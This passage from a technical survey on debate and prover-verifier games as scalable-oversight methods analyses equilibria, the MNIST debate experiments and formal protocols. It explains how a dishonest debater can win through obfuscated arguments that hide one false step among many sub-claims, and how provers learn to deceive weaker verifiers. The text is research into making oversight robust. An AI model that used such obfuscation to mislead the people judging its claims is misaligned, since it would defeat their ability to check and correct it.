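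These images are a difficulty for the constitutive reading. Suppose someone wrote a 5 and the liar won with 8. If being correct just means winning under best play, then 5 is not the correct answer. But with six pixels and a declared lie, the honest player did three percentage points better when the liar revealed first, so on at least 3% of the images the winner depended on who went first, which has no bearing on which digit someone wrote. The results also don't establish which digit the game would make correct, because a 5 might lose to both 8 and 9, and the experiments didn't include debates between two false digits.

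A defender of the constitutive reading could attribute the liar's wins to the search program, which only approximates best play. Some of those wins may well be search errors, but random errors wouldn't favour 8 and 9 so strongly, whereas a rule against showing blank pixels would. A defender could also argue that a game with a better judge or better rules would define the right digits. This argument faces the same objection as the choice between two and three debaters, because the reason for calling one game better comes from outside the games.

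The remaining option is to keep the constitutive reading for questions without an independent answer, perhaps including where to go on vacation. This is consistent, but the 88.9% does not support it, because that figure measures agreement with an independent answer. A vacation debate might also favour certain destinations because of what the rules allow debaters to show, just as this debate favoured 8 and 9. The researchers noticed that bias only because they had the labels.

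Later experiments with human and AI judges still rely on known answers. The judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is even told that every question has a single correct answer. Several of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges are less accurate with consultancy when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. However, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most findings on debate come from settings where the judge can't see the source material, and this was also true of the MNIST experiment.

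Real debates can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the equilibrium. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a debate between people about a short story. The debater with the correct answer lied about the plot, the opponent exposed the lie, and the correct answer lost. Under best play that debater might have won by telling the truth, so the loss is evidence about how the debater played, not about which answer the game defines.

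### When the best answers are true

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model in which one can calculate how far the equilibrium answer is from the truth. Their model starts with a set of possible worlds, a probability for each, and a function $\tau$ that measures how far an answer $a$ to question $q$ is from the truth in world $w$. The debaters learn which world is the actual one, choose their answers simultaneously and then argue. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome $o$, and the debate error is

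$$\tau(q, w, o).$$

A debate promotes truth if this error is zero in every Nash equilibrium and every possible world. This formalizes the tracking reading, because $\tau$ is part of the model before anyone makes an argument.

Most of their results concern a simple version called feature debate, which they based on the MNIST game. A world is a long list of features, like the pixels of an image. The question asks for the value of some function $f$ of these features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and each debater makes $N$ arguments. The judge starts with the correct probabilities, updates them properly on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate $\hat f$. If the debaters answered $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first one's payoff is

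$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

and the second one's is the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants the judge's estimate to end up close to its own answer and far from the other's.

After both debaters have answered, the one with the higher answer tries to push the estimate up and the other tries to push it down. The second to speak has an advantage, so the final estimate depends on the order. Let $\ell$ be the estimate when the debater pushing down speaks second, and $h$ the estimate when the debater pushing up speaks second. Kovařík and Carey prove that, if the speaking order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those between $\ell$ and $h$. The worst error under best play is the distance from the truth to $\ell$ or $h$, whichever is further away.

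If $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, the debate promotes truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. It can fail with just one more feature. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on. They are, but the judge initially gives each switch an even chance of being on. If each debater has only five arguments, the one who answers yes can reveal five switches, and the other reveals irrelevant facts. Five switches remain unknown, so the judge's estimate is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. This is the only optimal answer, whoever speaks first, even though the correct answer is 100%.

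Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs far more arguments than the other. They also describe unstable debates, such as one about whether an odd number of switches are on. One hidden switch is enough to keep the judge's estimate at 50%. If the judge expects most switches to be off, the estimate can instead swing from near 0 to near 1 and back with each switch that turns out to be on, and practically any answer is then optimal.

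A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's estimate drops sharply when the problem comes up and recovers once the opponent reveals the solution, but the opponent has used up an argument. The passport objection in the vacation debate has this form. If explaining it away took five statements instead of one, Alice might win because the debate ended before her opponent could finish.

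These examples suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of speaking, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The gap between $\ell$ and $h$ measures how much the order matters, and the worst error is at least half that gap. If swapping the order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. The MNIST results fit this. Swapping the order changed the honest player's win rate by about 3 percentage points when the liar had to declare a digit and by 14 to 17 points otherwise, and the judge was wrong much more often in the second case. But a debate can pass the test and still be badly wrong, as in the example of the ten switches, where the order makes no difference.

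### A unique answer from independent evidence

The order also stops mattering when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are. In this version there is a hidden yes-or-no fact, and the question is how probable a yes is given all the features. Each feature multiplies the odds of a yes by some factor, whatever the other features are. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the judge's final log-odds are

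$$p_0 + \mathrm{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N - \mathrm{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N.$$

Here $p_0$ is the judge's starting point, and $\mathrm{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N$ and $\mathrm{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N$ are the total strengths of the $N$ best arguments for yes and for no. Each debater uses its strongest arguments. Neither can weaken the other's arguments, so it makes no difference who speaks first, and $\ell$ equals $h$. Kovařík and Carey conclude that, if the strength of individual arguments is bounded, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both debaters give the probability that corresponds to this sum.

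That probability can still be on the wrong side of one half. Suppose yes and no are equally likely before any arguments are made. Four arguments for yes multiply the odds of yes by 4, 2, 2 and 2, and two arguments for no each divide them by 4. All the evidence gives odds of 32 to 16, so the true answer is 2/3. If each debater can make only two arguments, the debater for yes uses the 4 and one of the 2s, while the debater for no uses both of its arguments. The odds are then 8 to 16, and the unique equilibrium answer is 1/3. The two unused arguments for yes cause the whole error. In general, the error depends on how much more unused evidence one side has than the other, so a side with many weak arguments does badly in a short debate.

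The judge in this model also takes every argument at face value and ignores that debaters choose what to reveal. A shrewder judge might infer that a debater who finishes with a weak argument has nothing stronger left.

Truth does better when the importance of the features falls off quickly. In another version, each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, and the first feature can account for up to half of the variation in the answer, the second for a quarter, and so on. If $L$ limits how much the answer can vary overall, the error under best play is at most

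$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 16 arguments each, the error is at most a sixteenth of $L$, and with 100 it is less than a thousandth. Debaters can therefore get close to the truth long before they have revealed everything.

### Claims that an opponent can challenge

The prime-counting debate depends on Alice making claims about whole ranges of numbers and Bob challenging whichever one he thinks is false. In feature debate, nobody can claim anything beyond the single feature they reveal. Kovařík and Carey think that broader claims, and the commitments they create, are probably critical to whether debate works.

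An informal game that Irving and colleagues played among themselves shows why. Two players could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge couldn't. The players could say whatever they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel to the judge. Alice, who is honest, says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Bob has to keep inventing details until one can be checked with a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. The honest player usually won, though the group never ran this as a formal experiment.

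Claims also solve the problem of the ten switches. Alice says that all ten are on, and Bob has to name one that is off. He can't, so Alice wins, and the equilibrium answer is yes. The question about odd and even numbers also becomes easy. Alice says whether each half of the switches has an odd or even number on, and Bob disputes one of the halves. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after at most four rounds the judge checks a single switch.

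Both games have the same switches, and the judge can check them equally well in each. But the equilibrium answer to "Are all ten switches on?" is about 3% when debaters can only reveal switches, and yes when they can also make claims.

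## Debate when the players have limited computing power

The equilibrium of a debate also depends on what the debaters are able to work out. Best play means the best play available, so the same game can have one value for players with unlimited computing power and another for ordinary computers. If $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ are the sets of strategies that Alice and Bob can carry out, the best result Alice can guarantee herself is

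$$\max_{A \in \mathcal A}\; \min_{B \in \mathcal B}\; u_A(A,B).$$

Taking strategies away from Bob can only raise this number, and taking them away from Alice can only lower it.

Suppose $N$ is the product of two primes with a thousand digits each, and Alice claims that $N$ is itself prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $N$ into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of $N$. Bob disputes one range, she divides that range into ten, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then checks whether it divides $N$. If Bob has unlimited computing power, he can find a factor, dispute the range that contains it each time, and win, so the equilibrium answer is that $N$ is not prime. If he can't factor $N$, he has to guess which range to dispute, and he will almost never end up at one of the two factors. Only Bob's computing power has changed, but Alice now wins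 with a false claim. On the constitutive reading, $N$ would therefore be prime until someone built a computer that could factor it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on prover-estimator debate that both players may even know the claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor.

Limited computing power also makes it harder to define the answer to a single question. For any particular $N$, a very short program exists that prints one of its factors, even if nobody knows which program that is. So Bob still has a winning strategy for that $N$ even if he is restricted to short, fast programs. The restriction matters only if one strategy has to work for many different numbers. Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem by having the players choose their strategies before a question is drawn at random, but its result then holds only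 on average over questions.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe debates between people on physics questions, held under rules based on the original proposal. They countered several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, they added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen what came later in the debate. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

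Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims that together imply it. Exactly one sub-claim is false, but neither debater knows which, and the judge has time to check only one. Bob knows the conclusion is false, perhaps because he solved the problem another way, but he can only say that each sub-claim has a 1% chance of being false. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, Alice wins 99% of the time. She would win every time if all 100 were true, so the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart.

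Repeating the debate doesn't help much. It would take 459 random picks to have a 99% chance of finding the false sub-claim, so checking all 100 would be quicker. If each sub-claim rests on 100 others, and each of those on 100 more, a single error at the bottom is hidden among a million statements.

Some long arguments of this kind are honest, so the judge would be wrong to distrust them all. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest argument so complex that a few errors would ruin it, and so large that nobody could find those errors by searching at random. A dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest Bob says about an obfuscated argument. If the judge accepts both the honest argument and the obfuscated one, the debate isn't sound, and if the judge rejects both, it isn't complete.

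Barnes and Christiano also give a method for obfuscation. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. By the end, either the answer is true or the debater has enough plausible but false assumptions to defend it. Barnes and Christiano believe this works for every physics question they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also hard to judge. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of it laid out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a detail to side with the honest debater.

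Researchers built these arguments themselves, so they are evidence that obfuscation is possible in ordinary language, but not of how often trained systems would use it. The example with prime numbers might not fool a judge. Barnes and Christiano note that Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so his failure to find a factor means little. No such explanation was available in the physics debates.

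Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only what they have the resources to verify. The class of questions that debate can settle then falls from PSPACE to MA, the questions for which someone can write out a proof that a fast checker can verify using random numbers. They think we can still trust an argument if it is small enough for a debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. Later researchers have built protocols for both kinds of argument.

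### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments that are small enough to search. Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person could judge, so she can't hide an error in a sub-claim that nobody has worked out. Bob checks the steps and names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it in roughly the time it took her to write the argument.

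An honest player wins this game in polynomial time even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The game therefore has the same equilibrium answer whether or not the players' computing power is limited, as long as the question has a written argument of manageable length.

In this theory, the human-judgment oracle that replaces the judge is a function $\mathcal O$ that returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The debaters can consult it too, on the assumption that a capable model can predict what people would say. The protocol needs two debaters because nobody can look inside the oracle. Well-known theorems let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover, but they do not hold in general when the calculation depends on a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this problem by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols that work with one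 prover and an oracle, under extra conditions. According to Li and colleagues, either the result must stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, or the oracle must have a simple algebraic structure.

People don't all give the same verdict, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random with fixed probabilities. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step Alice excludes a study because of a methodological flaw, and she has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge asks multiple raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

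Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that the argument is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability shifts by at most $\epsilon$, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K\epsilon$. The number of human judgments then grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. Still, with $K = 1$, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples of the disputed step, assuming its logarithm is natural. The constants behind this figure come from a proof rather than a practical design, and a version the researchers checked by computer uses different ones.

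The debaters usually do most of the computation, because the judge has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a question of $n$ bits, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ can settle exactly the questions that debate can settle. Strictly, the theorem is about PSPACE/poly, in which the judge also gets some fixed advice for each length of question. Choosing at random which bits to read hardly reduces the number needed. If the answer depends on all of a million bits, even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time has to read about 17 bits.

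These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody knows whether the judge's work would still grow only logarithmically if their power were limited. The results also leave out the work of asking people for value judgments. But they suggest that the judge's time isn't the main obstacle. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write the whole argument and Bob has to check it. For a large change to a code base, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

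### Estimating where the error might be

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They continue with that sub-claim until they reach a question that the judge can answer. This method avoids writing everything out, and Bob doesn't have to find the false sub-claim.

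In the example with 100 sub-claims, Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim is then 99% likely to be true, but the conclusion is certainly false. To say this, Bob has to give probabilities for whole combinations of sub-claims. If he treated them as independent, he would imply a 37% chance that the conclusion is true ($0.99^{100}$), and Alice could profit from the inconsistency. As it is, she gains almost nothing by picking a true sub-claim, because Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. She could show that he was badly wrong by picking the false one, but she doesn't know which it is.

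The payoffs reward Alice for finding inconsistencies in Bob's estimates. Let $d$ be the number of levels in the debate, counted down to 0 at the judge's verdict. At level $k$, Alice receives

$$\rho^{-k}\, s_k\, (\text{new value} - \text{old estimate}).$$

The old estimate is the probability Bob gave the current claim one level earlier. The new value is 1 if the claim comes out true in a random draw from his latest estimates, and 0 otherwise. At the last level, the new value is the judge's verdict instead. Alice sets $s_k$ to $1$ if she thinks the old estimate was too low, $-1$ if she thinks it was too high, and $0$ if she thinks it was about right. Bob receives the negative of her payoff. The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, so the gain from finally exposing a dishonest Bob outweighs whatever Alice lost earlier. She also receives a small reward at the start if her answer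 agrees with a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

The number $\rho$ measures how stable her argument is. Suppose the correct answers to the sub-claims are $z$, and someone changes them at random so that each individual answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$ and every such way of changing the answers,

$$\mathbb P[\text{the conclusion flips}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

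An argument that needs all of its 100 sub-claims has a $\rho$ of 100, because making one random sub-claim false gives each a 1% chance of being wrong and always overturns the conclusion. This is a problem for an honest Alice whose 100 sub-claims are all true, because Bob can spread his doubts exactly as before and she can't find an estimate that is off by more than a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. Their soundness result holds even for unstable arguments, but completeness requires Alice to have a stable one. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the overall probability that each answer is wrong.

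If Alice can give correct, stable arguments on almost all questions, she can earn about $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average, whatever Bob does. If she is right on only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of them, Bob has a strategy that limits her to about $(1-\gamma)\rho^{-(d+1)}$. So in a Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice commits first, she answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions correctly, where $\epsilon$ allows for questions that break the assumptions and for slightly suboptimal play. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires each assumption to hold on all but one question in 25,600.

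The guarantee is only of the Stackelberg kind because the proof starts from a fixed Alice and repeatedly adjusts Bob's estimates until she can no longer tell them from the truth. Each adjustment uses the correct answers, so nobody can run the procedure, but it shows that a suitable Bob exists. He needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided the number of sub-claims at each step, $q$, is small. The bound on his size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 100 sub-claims. Alice could instead arrange the 100 sub-claims in pairs over seven levels, but each pair has a $\rho$ of 2, which multiplies to $2^7 = 128$ over the seven levels, so the argument as a whole is no more stable.

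A definition only requires that Bob's strategy exists. A more serious problem is that the guarantee holds only on average. If Alice is right on 95% of questions in equilibrium, the guarantee doesn't determine which ones, so the equilibrium doesn't define the correct answer to any particular question.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for each question. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. A set of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if the conclusion would flip if she were wrong about exactly those sub-claims. When the conclusion requires all 100 sub-claims to be true, each one is a sensitive block by itself. When it requires only a majority to be true, a block usually has to be larger.

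Fractional block sensitivity is the greatest total weight that one can spread over the sensitive blocks without putting more than 1 on any sub-claim:

$$\max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \;\text{ for every sub-claim } i, \qquad w_B \ge 0.$$

A high value means that there are many almost separate ways to overturn the conclusion, so an error has many places to hide. This linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimum, which determines where Bob should look:

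$$\min \sum_{i} t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive block } B, \qquad t_i \ge 0.$$

Bob gives each sub-claim a weight $t_i$, using as little total weight as possible while ensuring that the weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1. If the weights of all the sub-claims sum to more than a preset limit $\rho$, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. At the last step, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

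Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. (Li and colleagues use fractions of the papers instead of whole papers and get exactly 4.) If the claim is false and Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding an error is at least 17/66, or about one in four. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the claim, and the sensitivity would be 50.

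The same reasoning works for any way of combining sub-claims. If Alice's conclusion is false, then correcting all her wrong answers would flip it, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most $\rho$, and Bob lands in it with probability at least $1/\rho$. The debate then continues from another false answer. After $d$ levels,

$$\mathbb P[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

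With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an Alice who defends a false claim loses at least one run in 64 on average. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can require her to win every run. After 293 runs, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 99%, since $(63/64)^{293}$ is just under 0.01. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves, and the judge looks at no more than 293 of them.

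Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers, without knowing which of them are wrong. In the original protocol behind the PSPACE theorem, he had to find the false sub-claim himself, which may be much harder than it was for Alice to make it up. In this protocol, he can follow the same procedure however Alice lies, so honesty can be a dominant strategy.

However, honesty is dominant only if a stable argument exists. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, so the claim is true, and there is no other way to argue for it. With a limit of 4, Alice loses at once if she is honest. She does better to say that 66 papers support it. Sixteen of those don't, but in a debate with one level Bob picks one of them only 24% of the time. Arguing for the false answer would take 17 lies, so Alice still does slightly better arguing for the right one. But her best strategy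 is to exaggerate, and even exaggerating would almost certainly fail over many runs.

#### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound. They merge Bob and the judge into a single checker who sees the whole tree, may talk to Alice without limit, and asks the oracle at most $m$ questions. Suppose the sensitivity is at least $\rho$ at every step and no two leaves contain the same question. Then some other possible set of human verdicts reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most $m\rho^{-d}$. This is because some sensitive block gets only a small share of the checker's questions, and the two sets of verdicts differ only on that block.

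A checker who is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under any set of verdicts therefore needs

$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{d}$$

questions. For 99% reliability with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, that is at least 63. The 293 runs are within a factor of five of this minimum, and in general the protocol's cost exceeds it by no more than a logarithmic factor.

For the argument with 100 sub-claims that must all be true, the bound is 98 questions, so the checker has to look at almost all of them. Obfuscation in this case follows from the shape of the argument and from treating human judgment as a black box, rather than from one badly designed protocol. A long mathematical proof has the same shape, because one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims, and use prover-estimator debate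 for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

The other way to get past the bound is to stop treating human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods for doing this could work for people, because they would require something like the code that produces a person's judgments.

### What fixes the correct answer

Consider an honest Alice whose only argument for a true conclusion needs 100 true sub-claims. How she does depends on the game.

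| Game | What an honest Bob has to do | Result for this honest Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate, unlimited players | Find a false sub-claim | She wins |
| Recursive debate, limited players | Guess | She wins, but so do most liars |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Check every written step | She wins if she can write out every step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimate probabilities | She loses on average |
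| Block-sensitivity debate with $\rho = 4$ | Solve a linear program and pick at random | She loses at once |

The researchers define the correct answer before they define the game, which lets them say that the conclusion is true in all of these games and that some protocols fail to identify it. If winning in equilibrium were what made a conclusion correct, the correct answer would differ between these games.

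The definition uses a decomposition tree, in which a claim at the top splits into sub-claims until each one is simple enough for the oracle. Li and colleagues give every claim in the tree a value. If a claim $c$ is a leaf, its value $V(c)$ is the oracle's verdict on it. Any other claim has sub-claims $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ and a rule $f_c$ for combining them, such as "all of them" or "most of them", and its value is

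$$V(c) = f_c\big(V(c_1), V(c_2), \ldots\big).$$

This formula works from the leaves of the tree upwards, much as Tarski's definition of truth does, and involves no players. The oracle supplies the atomic facts. The theorems then show that, on suitable questions, a player defending the answer at the top of the tree wins by playing honestly.

Alice chooses the tree as she plays, and her choice affects whether she can win, but not which answer is correct. The theorems allow only decompositions in which correct answers to the sub-claims give the correct answer to the claim, so every permitted tree must lead to the same result. If people accepted two ways of breaking down the same question that gave different results, no answer would satisfy the assumptions and the theorems wouldn't apply.

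The second player also matters less than the word "debate" suggests. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Bob solves a linear program and draws a random number, which a judge with a computer could do without him. That would leave only Alice's argument and a way of spot-checking it. A single prover is also enough when the conditions for *How to Avoid Debate* hold.

Human deliberation can define correct answers without any game. Christiano calls one such definition HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who may do the same, down to some limit. The correct answer is the first person's final answer. Iterated amplification is a training method intended to produce this result. A person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the person and their helpers together, and the improved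 model then helps with harder questions. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Beth Barnes described debate as closely related to this method.

Debate can reach answers that an HCH tree of the same size can't, because people in HCH have to think of the smaller questions themselves, whereas in debate they only have to recognise a good breakdown when a debater presents it. For example, if a number $N$ has a large factor, a debater can name the factor and a person can confirm it with one division. In HCH nobody names it, so the people might have to divide up all the possible factors among astronomically many copies. If the tree is too small for that and they know no better method, the person at the top may never learn that $N$ isn't prime.

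That advantage comes from letting someone propose an argument, and it doesn't require correctness to depend on who wins. In the prover-estimator paper, the right answer depends only on which proofs exist. The contest is meant to give Alice a reason to find a proof and to spare the judge from reading all of it.

Limited computing power is a problem for HCH too. Its definition needs no opponent, but amplification has to approximate the tree with a real model. Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments may be an important limitation for amplification as well. A person may split a question into smaller ones that the model can't answer, and the resulting wrong answer can look just like an answer from a good breakdown unless someone expands the whole tree.

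## Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, the judge is a player that chooses its own rule for accepting claims, whereas in debate that rule is fixed before play begins. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version for neural networks. A strong prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message to a weaker verifier, which reads the question and the message and then answers. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no.

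The prover and verifier share a goal when the right answer is yes, so the prover gains by being as helpful as it can, but it gains by deceiving the verifier when the right answer is no. The verifier therefore has to look for messages that the prover can send convincingly only when the answer is yes.

One test case used images of 10 by 10 red and blue squares, with one small plus sign in each image. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue, but could look at only part of the image. During training, the prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim that the plus was blue.

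### The two loss functions

Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the prover's message and $y$ for the right answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The verifier gives each answer a probability $p_v$. Each player tries to minimise a loss, averaged over questions and messages:

$$\mathcal L_v = \mathbb E\big[-\log p_v(y \mid x,z)\big], \qquad \mathcal L_p = \mathbb E\big[-\log p_v(1 \mid x,z)\big].$$

The prover's and verifier's losses differ only in that the verifier's contains the right answer $y$ where the prover's contains 1. With base-2 logarithms, a player's loss is 0 if the verifier is certain of the answer that player wants, and 1 bit if the verifier gives that answer a probability of 50%. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

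### Eight orders of play

A strategy is a complete rule for handling every question. The equilibrium depends on whether the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier does, or they choose simultaneously, and on when they learn which question they face. Together, these factors give eight orders of play. The solution concept is Nash equilibrium if the players choose simultaneously and Stackelberg equilibrium if one commits first. For each order, Anil and colleagues ask whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

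| Order | Every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is sound and complete | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together, question | Yes | No | Failure to coordinate |
| Question, both together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
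| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Flooding |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier knows the question before choosing its strategy. It can then ignore the prover and always say "yes" or always say "no", whichever is right for that question, much as a short program can print a factor of one particular number.

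A small example from their proofs shows the other two problems. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is yes if the input is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either report the input truthfully or send 2 every time, so the message 1 proves that the input is 1. In a good protocol, the prover reports truthfully and the verifier answers yes only when the message is 1.

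Suppose the prover commits first. If it reports truthfully, the verifier is always right and gives yes a probability of zero when the input is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover always sends 2, the verifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is only 1 bit. The prover therefore sends uninformative messages. This happens because the loss is logarithmic. A well-calibrated verifier gives yes a probability of 50% on average whatever the prover reveals, but lowering that probability adds more to the loss than raising it by the same amount removes. If the prover's loss were instead the probability of a no, it would average one half with either strategy.

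Now suppose they choose simultaneously, the prover always sends 2, and the verifier assigns yes a 50% probability after every message. The verifier can't improve, because the messages contain no information. The prover can't improve either, because the verifier ignores what it sends. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the good protocol, but moving from one to the other requires both players to change strategy.

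A verifier that commits to its strategy first can avoid the outcome in which the prover always sends 2. Suppose it commits to assigning yes a probability of 99% after the message 1 and 1% after any other message. The prover's average loss is then about 3.3 bits if it reports truthfully and 6.6 bits if it always sends 2, so it reports truthfully. The verifier's loss falls from 1 bit to about 0.015 bits.

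The general argument assumes that a complete and sound rule is available to the verifier. If the verifier commits to that rule, the prover can convince it exactly when the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is then zero, which no other rule can beat, so the protocol is an equilibrium. Conversely, suppose the verifier's rule is not complete or not sound. Then either some question whose answer is yes has no convincing message, or some question whose answer is no has one, which the prover will send. Either way, the verifier's loss is above zero and it would do better to switch to the complete and sound rule, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

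This argument has a small gap, but only if the prover chooses its strategy before seeing the question. If the verifier in the example used probabilities of exactly 100% and 0%, the prover's average loss would be infinite whatever it did, because it can never get a yes when the input is 0. It would then have no reason to be truthful when the input is 1. In this case, the theorem holds only if the prover breaks such ties in the verifier's favour.

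For simplicity, Anil and colleagues assume that equilibria are unique. This is hard to reconcile with their own coordination problem, which has both a useful equilibrium and a useless one. Even when the verifier commits first, a game usually has many equilibria, because the players could swap the meanings of two messages, but those equilibria all give the same answers.

In their experiments, Anil and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria because Stackelberg equilibria are harder to compute. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to test whether it could learn to deceive the verifier. On the images with a plus sign, the best of four training runs produced a verifier with 100% precision against the retrained prover and 99% against messages optimised directly to fool it. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had zero precision on both tests.

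### The right answer as an input

The verifier's loss depends on the right answer $y$, so whoever sets up the game must already have correctly answered questions. Suppose the questions ask which numbers below 32 are prime, and someone has wrongly labelled 27 as prime. If the verifier has a rule that fits all the labels, it will accept 27 as prime in equilibrium. Rejecting 27 would increase its loss, so the game can't define which numbers are prime.

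The equilibrium does define what counts as a proof. In the image experiment, nobody told the players that a message should contain a position. A particular message counts as proof of a blue plus because the verifier has learned to look where it points. So the constitutive reading suits the proofs in this game, while the answers need the tracking reading. This is the reverse of debate, where the judge's rule is given in advance and the answer follows from it.

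### The set that a verifier defines

A verifier can also define correct answers without any labels, if someone fixes its rule in advance. Let $V$ be a deterministic verifier, so that $V(x,z)$ is always 1 (accept) or always 0 (reject) for a given question and message. It defines the set of questions for which some message makes it accept:

$$L_V = \{x : V(x,z) = 1 \text{ for some } z\}.$$

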